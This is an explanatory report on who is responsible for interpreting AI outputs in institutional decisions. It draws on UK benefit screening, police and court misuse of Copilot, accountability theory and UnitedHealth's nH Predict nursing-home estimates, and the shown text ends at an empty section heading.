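# Responsibility for Interpreting AI Outputs in Organisational Decisions

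## What it means to be responsible for interpreting an AI output

Banks, hospitals, insurers and government departments now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about individuals. For example, a bank's system scores a loan application, and a welfare department's system picks out benefit claims that may be wrong. An output is whatever the system produces, such as a score, a flag, a summary, a draft letter or a completed action. Interpretive responsibility is a person's duty to decide what an output means for the case at hand and how far to rely on it, and to answer for that interpretation. The term is descriptive and is not an established legal term. The usual assurance that a human makes the decision does not address this duty.

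### Four acts inside "a human decided"

For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model, software that learns patterns from past cases, on claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. The model picks out claims for a check called Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's position that the model only helps to select cases and that a member of staff will always make the decision on them. In a written answer that October, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister similarly said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

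Even if both statements are accurate, neither establishes who works out what a selection means. The model produces an output when it marks a claim. Somebody interprets the mark by saying what it shows about the claimant. Somebody then decides whether to phone the claimant, ask for bank statements, suspend the payment or do nothing. Somebody also signs the decision, so that it goes out under an official's name.

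One caseworker might interpret an AI score, make the decision and sign it off within ten minutes. In a larger office, an analyst might label a score of 0.71 "high risk", a caseworker might act on that label, and a team leader might approve the day's batch. The interpretation happened when the analyst chose the label, or earlier, when someone set the score at which the label appears. A human still made the decision, but the caseworker and team leader, whose names are on the file, may not realise that anyone interpreted the score.

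*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the supervision of AI systems in a similar way, into a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. In its example, a radiologist using a tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans spots a false alarm, judges that it endangers the patient, chooses to override it and changes the report. Within monitoring, the paper also separates having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly, because a person can manage one and fail at the next. The loop leaves out signing, but an organisation needs to include it because the signature is often the only one of the four acts that an outsider can see.

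### Four questions for a reading

Interpreting an output means answering four questions about it, and the benefit reviews show how each can go wrong.

Whoever interprets an AI output needs to know what it measures. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the British advice and training body Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that a Universal Credit claim "at risk of being incorrect" could mean the department is paying the claimant too much or too little, not only that fraud is suspected. An official who reads "incorrect" as "dishonest" misinterprets the output even when the model is right, and may pursue someone to whom the department owes money.

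Interpreting an AI output responsibly includes asking how reliable the tool is for the kind of case at hand, because its average reliability across all claims can hide a poor record with some of them. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, cited by IBTimes UK, earlier tools used by the Department for Work and Pensions disproportionately flagged claimants who were older, disabled or from outside the UK. If that pattern reflects false alarms, the same flag deserves less weight when the claimant belongs to one of those groups.

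Interpreting an AI output includes asking what it leaves out. A model works from the data it receives, which may not include last week's phone call or the hospital stay that explains a gap in someone's earnings. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that one hope for human oversight is that people judge single or unusual cases better than machines do. That can only happen if someone looks for what is missing. The claimant is often the best person to ask, but the DWP keeps some of its model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, so a claimant may not know what needs explaining.

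Interpreting an AI output includes judging what action it justifies. A flag that justifies a phone call may not justify stopping a payment. Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* (2026) states that another kind of flag, which banks raise when an account seems to break a benefit's rules on savings or time abroad, "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". The same release opens by putting "benefits cheats" on notice, and a caseworker could absorb either message.

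### A flag that is right three times in ten

People often get the arithmetic of reliability wrong. For example, a model might check 1,000 benefit claims, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are correct, and flag 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

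Of the 135 flags, 40 (about 30%) are right. The model wrongly flags a small share of correct claims, but there are nineteen times as many correct claims as wrong ones, so false flags outnumber true ones by more than two to one.

An official who opens one of the 135 files sees a label, say "high risk", and none of this. If a colleague has told her that the model catches 80% of wrong claims, she may well conclude that this claim has an 80% chance of being wrong. The model's overall accuracy would not help her either. It sorts 895 claims in 1,000 correctly, which is nearly 90%, and its flags are still wrong seven times in ten. (A model that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.)

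The "high risk" label has some basis, since a flagged claim is about six times as likely to be wrong as a claim picked at random. Checking the 135 flagged files would turn up 40 errors, compared with about seven in 135 random files, so the model is useful for choosing which files to check. But it is a poor basis for suspending payments, because most of the people who lost their money would have made a correct claim. The label is misleading when used for that purpose, and the screen doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

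The 30% also applies only to this set of claims, because it depends on how many of them are wrong. If 200 claims in 1,000 were wrong, the same model would raise 160 true flags and 80 false ones, so two flags in three would be right. If only 20 were wrong, it would raise 16 true flags and 98 false ones, and about one in seven would be right. Low rates are realistic for benefit claims. The minister's answer put benefit fraud at 2.2%, though that figure covers fraud alone and is not a count of wrong claims.

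A similar drop happened in practice with an earlier DWP algorithm that marked housing benefit claims as high risk. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, reports that the department justified the national rollout with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount. The Guardian reported that, according to official figures for three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate and about £4.4 million had been spent on checks that saved nothing. The drop could have come from a change in the share of wrong claims, an unrepresentative pilot or an outdated model. An official who kept relying on the pilot figure would have misread most of the flags she received.

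The Administrative Fairness Lab found that 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error. That figure describes the review programme in general, not the new model, whose rate could be better or worse. Staff will need to know the model's own rate before they can interpret its selections.

### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

Suppose the official suspends a correct claim and the claimant misses the rent. "Who is responsible?" could now mean several different things.

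Responsibility for interpreting an AI output could be a question of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a manager, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, since without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still secure redress.

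This narrow definition excludes much of what is called accountability. If the DWP published its model's error rates, it would be more transparent, but for Bovens this would not amount to accountability until a specific forum scrutinised the department's conduct. Instructions to staff are a form of control, but they don't in themselves oblige anyone to justify their conduct. By the same standard, the statement that "staff remain responsible" is incomplete until it specifies who can question them.

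Causal responsibility is a separate matter. The official helped to cause the missed rent, and so did the analyst who set the threshold for a flag, the developer who trained the model and perhaps a clerk who mistyped a date. Being one cause among many does not make a person answerable for the whole result. Blame is a moral judgement that depends on what someone knew and could have done. An accountable official may explain herself and receive no blame, because a forum can approve of conduct as well as condemn it. Legal liability is whatever consequence the law attaches to the event, such as a duty to pay compensation, and it often falls on the organisation. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law, with wide exceptions for the state in criminal law.

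### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions, Thompson (1980) argues in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He thinks blaming the person at the top, or everyone together, distorts what responsibility means, and would judge each person by what they caused and what they could have done otherwise. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, concedes that the harm may still exceed the sum of everyone's shares of blame. His remedy is to appoint overseers in advance, with a specific duty to find and correct faults in how the organisation works. Bovens considers the same difficulty for a forum that must hold an organisation to account. The forum can hold responsible the organisation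 itself, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each person for their own contribution. He finds the last option morally the most adequate, but it requires the forum to discover who did what.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), traces the gap to a different source, machines that go on learning in use. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they know about and control. The operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the manual describes what the machine will do. A machine that goes on learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, which leaves nobody responsible. One of his cases is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, designed to make missed cancers very unlikely at the expense of more false alarms. The obvious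 safeguard would be an expert who checks each diagnosis and takes responsibility for it, but Matthias points out that hospitals want the system precisely where they have no such expert. Researchers disagree about whether such gaps are real. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), for instance, in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, attribute them to choices in the design of systems and institutions.

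### When it is fair to hold someone to a reading

An organisation can fairly hold a person responsible for interpreting an AI output only if that person has knowledge, time, access to the evidence, authority to disagree and someone to answer to. These five conditions draw heavily on Sterz and colleagues, who argue that people overseeing an AI system are morally responsible only if they have enough power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation and enough control over their own actions. They argue that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. The five conditions concentrate on what an organisation can supply or withhold.

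The person responsible must know what the output measures and how often it is wrong in similar cases. This knowledge need not be complete. It would be enough for the benefits official to know that about three in ten flags are right. Schmitz and Bryson similarly require that staff who work with an AI system be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. On Thompson's account, ignorance is not an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent, so an official who never asked for the error rate has a weaker excuse than one whose department refused to provide it.

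Access to the evidence is a separate condition, because the official cannot tell from knowledge of the model alone whether this claim is among the 40 or the 95. She also needs the file, and probably a conversation with the claimant. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when the relevant information is hidden, late or scattered across several systems.

She also needs time to use it. At half an hour each, the 135 flagged files take about 68 hours. If a manager allows eleven hours, she has about five minutes a file, and in that time most people will read little more than the label.

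People responsible for interpreting an AI output need real authority to disagree with it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, suggests that people notice when they lack a real choice. They asked 274 participants to watch over a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the final round, every action led to a crash. Participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those in any other group, and felt they had known less and done less to cause it. Reducing the options from six to two made no significant difference. The single-option group could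 have rejected the one action offered, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt in a simulation with no real stakes, not how much blame would be fair. The group with one option made the best decisions, because the AI system had been set up to keep the right action available in the earlier rounds. This complicates the case for giving humans more say, since letting people overrule a system that good makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

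An official answers to what Bovens calls a forum, a particular person or body that can ask why she read the flag as she did and can act on the answer. Expecting to be asked may make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it, even when they have doubts. If an official has to justify only her disagreements with the system, she is not answerable for the readings in which she agrees with it.

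If the department has withheld the error rate, or allowed only five minutes per file, it can't fairly hold the official who signed fully responsible for misreading the output. Some of the responsibility belongs to more senior people. Thompson places it with those who had the knowledge and power to change a defective arrangement but did not.

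## How AI outputs enter ordinary institutional decisions

Whether an official has the knowledge, time and authority to interpret an AI system's output depends a good deal on how the system came into use. Her organisation may buy or commission a system for a particular job, a supplier may add an AI feature to software the organisation already uses, or staff may open a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask it questions. Approval and record-keeping tend to be less thorough for added features than for commissioned systems, and least thorough for chatbots.

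### Who lets the system in

A purchased or commissioned system usually has a sponsor, a contract and a business case before anyone uses it. Some governments require more. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, requires federal agencies to assess how an automated decision system could affect people's rights and the fairness of decisions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies comply. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian study that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

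The DWP's Universal Credit model is a formal project of this kind. IBTimes UK reports that the department's permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, has explained the trial's purpose and said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. People therefore know where to send questions about the trial as a whole, but the department's assurances do not establish who interprets a selection in an individual case.

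Formally buying an AI tool doesn't guarantee that anyone has considered who is responsible for interpreting its outputs. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). When problems appeared, staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate them.

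An AI feature added to existing software can be introduced with much less formality than a standalone tool. A children's services team might have used the same case-management system for ten years before it gains a button for summarising a child's record. The UK technology trade body techUK distinguishes these embedded features from standalone tools in its evidence to the Department for Education on children's social care. Approval may consist of an administrator switching on a setting or a manager renewing a licence, and the only record may be the supplier's release note. Because staff already use the software, there is no obvious occasion to ask who will interpret the new feature's output.

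Suppliers may also bring AI into an office without the office choosing it. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work with AI in the UK public sector. One said that the few specialist suppliers to councils want to add their own AI and charge for it, and another described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes. The sample was small and recruited largely through professional contacts, so it can't show how common this is.

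Staff often use general chatbots without anyone's approval. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly" and pasting internal case notes into it, although national guidance prohibits civil servants from entering personal data. One interviewee said that ChatGPT had well over a thousand council users a month. Any record of this use is in an individual's account history. Only the person who typed the question is in a position to interpret the answer, and a colleague who receives the resulting paragraph may not know that it needs interpreting.

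In November 2025 a safety group led by West Midlands Police and Birmingham City Council judged a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv to be high risk, and the visiting fans could not attend. The police report behind the decision cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* (2026) reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, first attributed the error to "social media scraping" and later to a Google search, and told MPs, "We do not use AI." He then discovered that the match had come from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and apologised. Guildford had earlier said that the match was one element in a document of eight or nine pages. But by his own account, neither he nor his assistant chief constable knew that the report contained an AI output, so neither could have asked how reliable it was.

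Official approval of an AI tool can set conditions for its use, but staff may still go beyond them. Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. The police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC (2026), is now investigating allegations that a detective there used it to create policy decisions, to assess risk and to justify decisions. If the allegations are true, the detective used a tool approved for drafting to make decisions, which no one had authorised. This is easy to imagine when officers can type both kinds of request into the same text box. The approval did at least give investigators a dated set of conditions against which to judge the detective's conduct.

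### How far this has gone

The most useful recent figures come from UK finance, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, according to the summary in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the figure was 75% of 118 firms. Some of the rise may be due to changes in the mix of firms and the scope of the questions. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, and describe only those firms, not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, so any percentage of "systems" depends heavily on a few big institutions.

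In most of these firms, a person still has to interpret the AI's output. Four in five of the full-survey firms had deployed AI agents, which take a series of actions without a person approving each one. But the agents mostly supported decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

Those people's limited knowledge of the tools is more worrying. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, and 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. For these, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contract terms. A credit officer who wants to know how often a purchased model is wrong about self-employed applicants may find that nobody at her firm knows.

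On paper, firms have assigned responsibility. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, 94% of respondents have firm-wide AI policies, and business leaders and executives are typically responsible for "AI systems and outputs". These are accountable officials, senior people who answer for a system as a whole and may never see an individual case. A firm could truthfully report this arrangement without having told any loan officer what a score of 640 means.

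A good deal of AI use also happens outside formal policies. In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, reported in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 92% said that at least one large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) had been built or was running outside their bank's formal governance. The figure warrants some caution because two of the survey's three backers, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI products to banks, and SAS also sells tools for governing them. It is compatible with the UK result, since a bank can have a policy and still have a model running outside it.

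Figures for government are less precise. Lyu and colleagues quote the Local Government Association's finding that 95% of UK councils are "using or exploring" generative AI, a category that includes councils that have only begun to look into it. Canada's federal government has published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 organisations, but Das and colleagues found that only 39% of them, or about 160, were in production and 44% were still in development.

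### What the next official sees

AI outputs change the next person's work in different ways, and these differences matter more than the underlying technology. A score leaves the evidence most intact. Canada's border agency, for instance, uses probabilistic models to score the risk of low-value courier packages. The officer gets a number and can still open the package. Problems arise when someone converts the number into a label. If the cut-off for "high risk" is 0.70, packages scoring 0.69 and 0.71 get different labels although their estimated risks are nearly the same. An officer can allow for this only if they see the score and the cut-off, not just the label.

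Case selection is harder to correct because it determines which files staff open. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claims, ten of the 865 that the model does not flag are wrong, and no caseworker looks at them. The DWP can keep its promise that its staff will decide every case "selected for targeted case review" without anyone reviewing these ten. The department may be underpaying some of these claimants, who would have gained from a review.

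The department can learn about missed claims only by opening some unflagged files at random. At a rate of ten errors in 865, a random hundred would turn up about one, and a manager with a backlog will see the other 99 reviews as wasted. But without that sample, the department can't tell what the model misses or whether it chooses better than chance. Neither of the reported figures can replace the sample. The department told IBTimes UK that reviews had saved £1.7 billion, but that is a total for the whole programme. IBTimes UK also reports the Administrative Fairness Lab's 21% error-finding rate, but doesn't give the period or describe the cases reviewed. That rate would be a demanding benchmark for the model if staff had picked those cases because they looked suspicious, but an easy one if they had picked them at random.

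AI outputs can enter a decision as summaries that people read instead of the full file. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, UK immigration judges have been trained to use a restricted version of Copilot that produces case outlines, timelines, evidence summaries and lists of the issues in dispute. These can then fill in a decision template. The judges may not use the tool for analysis and remain solely responsible for their judgments, and the courts service says it plays no part in weighing evidence. But identifying the issues in dispute requires interpretation. If the list omits one of an asylum seeker's arguments, the template has no heading for it, and a judge with two weeks to deliver a decision has to notice that it is missing. The judge still has the original documents and can check them.

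Social workers who use AI to transcribe their notes may be unable to check the transcript against the original audio. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) points out that the recordings aren't kept. The transcript then becomes the evidence, and if a mother says in court that she never used the words attributed to her, there is no recording to check. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that such tools are already "impacting the integrity of written documents".

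Professionals ordinarily decide what the evidence means before writing it up, and often discover while writing that they haven't quite decided. With an AI draft, the words come first and the professional checks them for mistakes. *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that in a pilot at Swindon Borough Council, an AI tool cut the average time for writing up an adult social care assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. Much of the time saved was presumably typing, but some may have been thinking, and a time measurement can't separate the two.

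*Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes how this problem arose in the Family Court case *Cornwall Council v M and F*. The council wanted care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote several expert reports without at first disclosing that she had used Copilot. She later said that it had helped to organise information and draft text but had done no analysis and formed no conclusions, and that she had verified everything and kept full professional responsibility. Two of her later reports still contained Copilot's remarks about its own drafting, including one that recommended a version as shorter and more likely to withstand cross-examination. She testified that Copilot had generated one entire report from her notes, but that the opinions in it were hers.

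The court gave her evidence no significant weight. It accepted that some AI help is acceptable and some is not, and was concerned that generating an entire report from notes had strayed into letting the AI be the author. It also found that her evidence lacked rigour and clarity, so the ruling does not establish that using Copilot was enough to discredit the report, or that the report's conclusions about the family were wrong. The case suggests that a declaration of responsibility gives little assurance by itself, since she had made a full one and the stray remarks suggested that she had not read her own report closely.

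Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) opposed two extradition appeals with a document citing two cases that did not exist, and that a second document repeated them. The CPS accepted that AI had probably invented the cases but attributed the "critical failing" to the reviewing lawyer, who had not checked them. False citations are among the easiest errors to catch in a draft because a lawyer can look them up, whereas it takes much longer to find a sentence that makes a hesitant witness sound certain.

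### Where the discretion goes

An older theory predicts some of this. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, examines how computers affect officials' discretion, their freedom to choose within the rules. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant, hears their story and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official types the applicant's details into a form, and the software steers what she can do next. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the paper gives Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. The remaining staff build and run the systems, manage the process, or deal with questions and complaints.

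On this account, discretion moves from caseworkers to the analysts who specify the software. If a law gives extra money to people who live alone, for example, a caseworker would once have decided what "alone" meant for each applicant, but an analyst now defines it for everyone in a specification that no applicant reads. Bovens and Zouridis saw this as a constitutional problem because the usual controls on officials focus on decisions in individual cases.

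The theory describes case selection rather well. Whoever sets the threshold for a Universal Credit review makes a choice that used to belong, at least in part, to caseworkers. But its claim that front-line officials disappear does not fit most current uses of AI. About 86% of the systems on Canada's register are for government employees, and according to the entries, trained staff generally keep their authority. Das and colleagues follow earlier research in arguing that public-sector algorithms often redistribute discretion instead of removing it. A tool that flags cases moves a choice to the earlier point when someone decides what deserves attention. When a tool summarises documents, the officer remains, but her task changes from interpreting to verifying.

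Machine learning also makes it harder to tell who designed a decision rule. An analyst wrote the rule for traffic fines, but a model trained on old cases learns its pattern from what earlier officials did, which is why Das and colleagues call administrative data "frozen bureaucratic interpretations". If caseworkers once checked disabled claimants more closely, they found more errors among them, and a model trained on those cases can reproduce that habit years later in risk scores that are not attributed to anyone. When a supplier builds the model, as outside vendors did for 38% of the Canadian systems, people outside the organisation make some of the design choices.

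General chatbots shift discretion the other way, towards front-line staff. In an assault case described in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a victim's statement that would secure "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The officer, rather than a system designer, wrote that instruction, and so had a new power to shape evidence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Bovens and Zouridis were therefore right that discretion moves, but with AI it can move to the person who sets a threshold, a supplier, long-retired caseworkers or a constable using a chatbot, and an organisation has to find out who holds it.

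### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada's public register of AI systems lists each system's purpose, main users, developer, status and data sources. Das and colleagues read all 409 entries for what they convey about human judgement and found little. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures. Many entries for systems labelled as pilots openly admit uncertainty, while many for established tools claim accuracy or don't mention error. Candour about error is generally more important for established tools, because officials will rely on them most.

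The border agency's Fuzzy Search, the starkest example, produces ranked matches and security flags for travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. The entry contains little information about what officers do with a flag. They may be free to ignore it, they may have to act on it, or they may have come to use flags as an informal rule of thumb. An officer who is free to ignore a flag should answer for stopping the traveller, but if she must act on it, the person who wrote that instruction should answer instead.

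Das and colleagues studied the register's descriptions and did not watch anyone work, so an entry that doesn't mention training or instructions doesn't prove that officers lack them. The border agency may have a detailed manual, but an outsider trying to hold the agency to account can't tell. She may also be unable to find a tool on the register at all. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to process visa and permit applications, amid wide public concern, but the researchers could not find it on the register by name. The department may have left it out or listed it under another description, and an applicant who was refused a study permit with Chinook's help would have no way of knowing which.

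## How responsibility for interpretation gets lost

An organisation can list everyone who handles an AI output and still have nobody who interprets it. The best-documented example comes from American health insurance, where a company used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need in a nursing home. Former employees say the estimates largely determined when payment stopped. The company says physicians made every refusal based on the patient's own circumstances. Two government scandals, Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, are useful comparisons because officials automated different things and still lost track of responsibility.

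### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. When a member leaves hospital for a nursing home, the insurer reviews the stay as it happens, so a refusal stops payment while the member is still there. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, handed these reviews to naviHealth in July 2019 and bought the firm the next year. It renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

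Ross and Herman (2023) describe how the tool works in *Finalist*, a collection of their investigations for the health news site STAT. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and returns an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. It estimated a stay of 17 days for one man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease.

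That number describes how long similar patients stayed, which doesn't establish when this man could safely go home. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable", because people also leave when their money runs out or when they have family to look after them. The estimate is based on an average, so even if it were accurate, many patients would need longer.

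UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, gives the company's account of who does what. About 2,000 care coordinators (the case managers of the STAT reports), mostly nurses and therapists, work directly with patients and nursing homes. They are allowed to approve care but not to refuse it. They use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help decide when to next review whether the stay is medically necessary. If a coordinator can't establish that it is, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who reviews the patient's records individually. According to the filing, only these physicians refuse coverage, and they do so without relying on nH Predict.

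On this account, the estimate is a planning aid and a physician is responsible for every refusal. The dispute is about whether the work was done that way.

### How the estimate became a deadline

In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. Ross and Herman report that her medical notes recorded extreme pain and that she could not dress or use the toilet without help. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

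The medical director treated an estimate about other patients as a finding about Walter. The estimate, 16.6 days, had no range attached, and the decimal point made it look like a measurement. Walter's case shows how an estimate can enter a file as a fact, but a single case can't establish how common the practice was. The case also slightly predates naviHealth's work for UnitedHealth, so it doesn't contradict the company's account of its own plans.

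Later training documents would have made the same mistake easier to make. They told case managers to mention the tentative discharge date at the first visit, so that a refusal would not surprise the patient. If a nurse objected that a patient could not leave safely, case managers were to reply, in part, that the projection was based on comparison with similar patients, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A company spokesperson said the purpose was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Even so, the question leaves the nurse to show why the estimate is wrong for this patient, when the insurer should have to show that it is right.

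### Everyone relied on someone else's check

Amber Lynch, a former naviHealth case manager, told Ross and Herman that families sometimes screamed at her when payment was about to stop. She would explain that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. This was true under the company's rules, but it also meant that she could pass on a case she had doubts about and expect someone better qualified to catch any mistake.

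The physicians, in turn, received files that a nurse or therapist had already assembled. In 2021 case managers complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for continued care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting as well as they could. A senior manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file. If the supervisor was right, the case managers were relying on a full review that the physician may not have been doing.

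naviHealth also sent some requests straight to physicians. Until November 2023, frontline staff could not approve nursing-home rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes, among other groups. The company said that these cases were complex and needed a physician's expertise. A current and a former employee said that the physicians almost always refused them. The company rejected that description but also said that it did not know its own refusal rates. Without those rates, it could not tell whether sending a case to a physician gave the patient a more careful review or simply a slower refusal.

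A naviHealth manager pointed to patients' ability to appeal as a safeguard. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that about 90% of the refusals they appeal are reversed, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. The 90% figure is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* explains, though many reports wrongly describe it as the tool's error rate. On the lawsuit's figures, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals, about two of which would succeed, and nobody would re-examine the other 998. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among the 998 could be much lower. Still, a reversal rate anywhere near 90% on appeal suggests that the earlier checks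 missed many errors.

An organisation could learn from lost appeals, but former case managers told Ross and Herman that naviHealth's supervisors treated a high number of appeals as a performance problem. One said her supervisor had her request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, to restart the review, and that a new refusal nearly always followed within days. The company replied that a patient's circumstances can change, for instance when someone installs a wheelchair ramp, and that it sometimes disagrees with the outside body that decides appeals.

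### Targets for matching the projection

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected, then cut this to less than 1% in 2023. The target applied to the combined stays of each case manager's patients. For example, if ten patients were projected to stay a total of 100 days, the 2023 target required their actual stays to total less than 101 days.

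One patient who needed ten extra days would therefore put the case manager nine days over, and she could recover those days only if other patients left earlier than projected. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those that ended because the patient had gone back to hospital, so a patient who deteriorated and was readmitted would apparently have improved the case manager's figures.

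Lynch said the company fired her for missing her goals, which included this one, and for filing paperwork late. The company says the target drew on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. It also says physicians base refusals on Medicare's criteria, not on a performance goal. The target itself is documented, but the evidence that case managers felt pressure to comply comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

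Experiments have found that people often defer to a machine's advice even without such an incentive. A target like this adds a penalty for disagreeing. It also removes the evidence of whether the tool works, because once staff have to make stays match the projections, a close match no longer shows that the projections are accurate. Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies depend partly on officials having different moral outlooks, since they can correct one another's mistakes. A 1% margin gives case managers little room to act on a different view of a patient.

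### A method that outsiders could not examine

A case manager can question an estimate more effectively if she knows what it is based on. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth had published no study of how nH Predict performed in practice, and it would not say exactly where the data came from or which kinds of patients the database included. The case manager who received the 17-day estimate wondered whether the earlier patients had received the right amount of care, but she had no way to find out.

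Patients and their doctors usually knew less. A Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients said she often found the tool's report only after filing a legal complaint. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes the lawsuit's allegation that the company told employees the reports were proprietary and could not be shared. naviHealth told Ross and Herman that it routinely shared the findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself. But a family that receives only a discharge date can't point out that the comparison group was wrong for a patient with a feeding tube, for example.

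In this case the vendor and the insurer belonged to the same group, so a contract with an outside supplier does not explain the secrecy. UnitedHealth could have examined the method and explained it to its own staff.

### The people who knew and the people who decided

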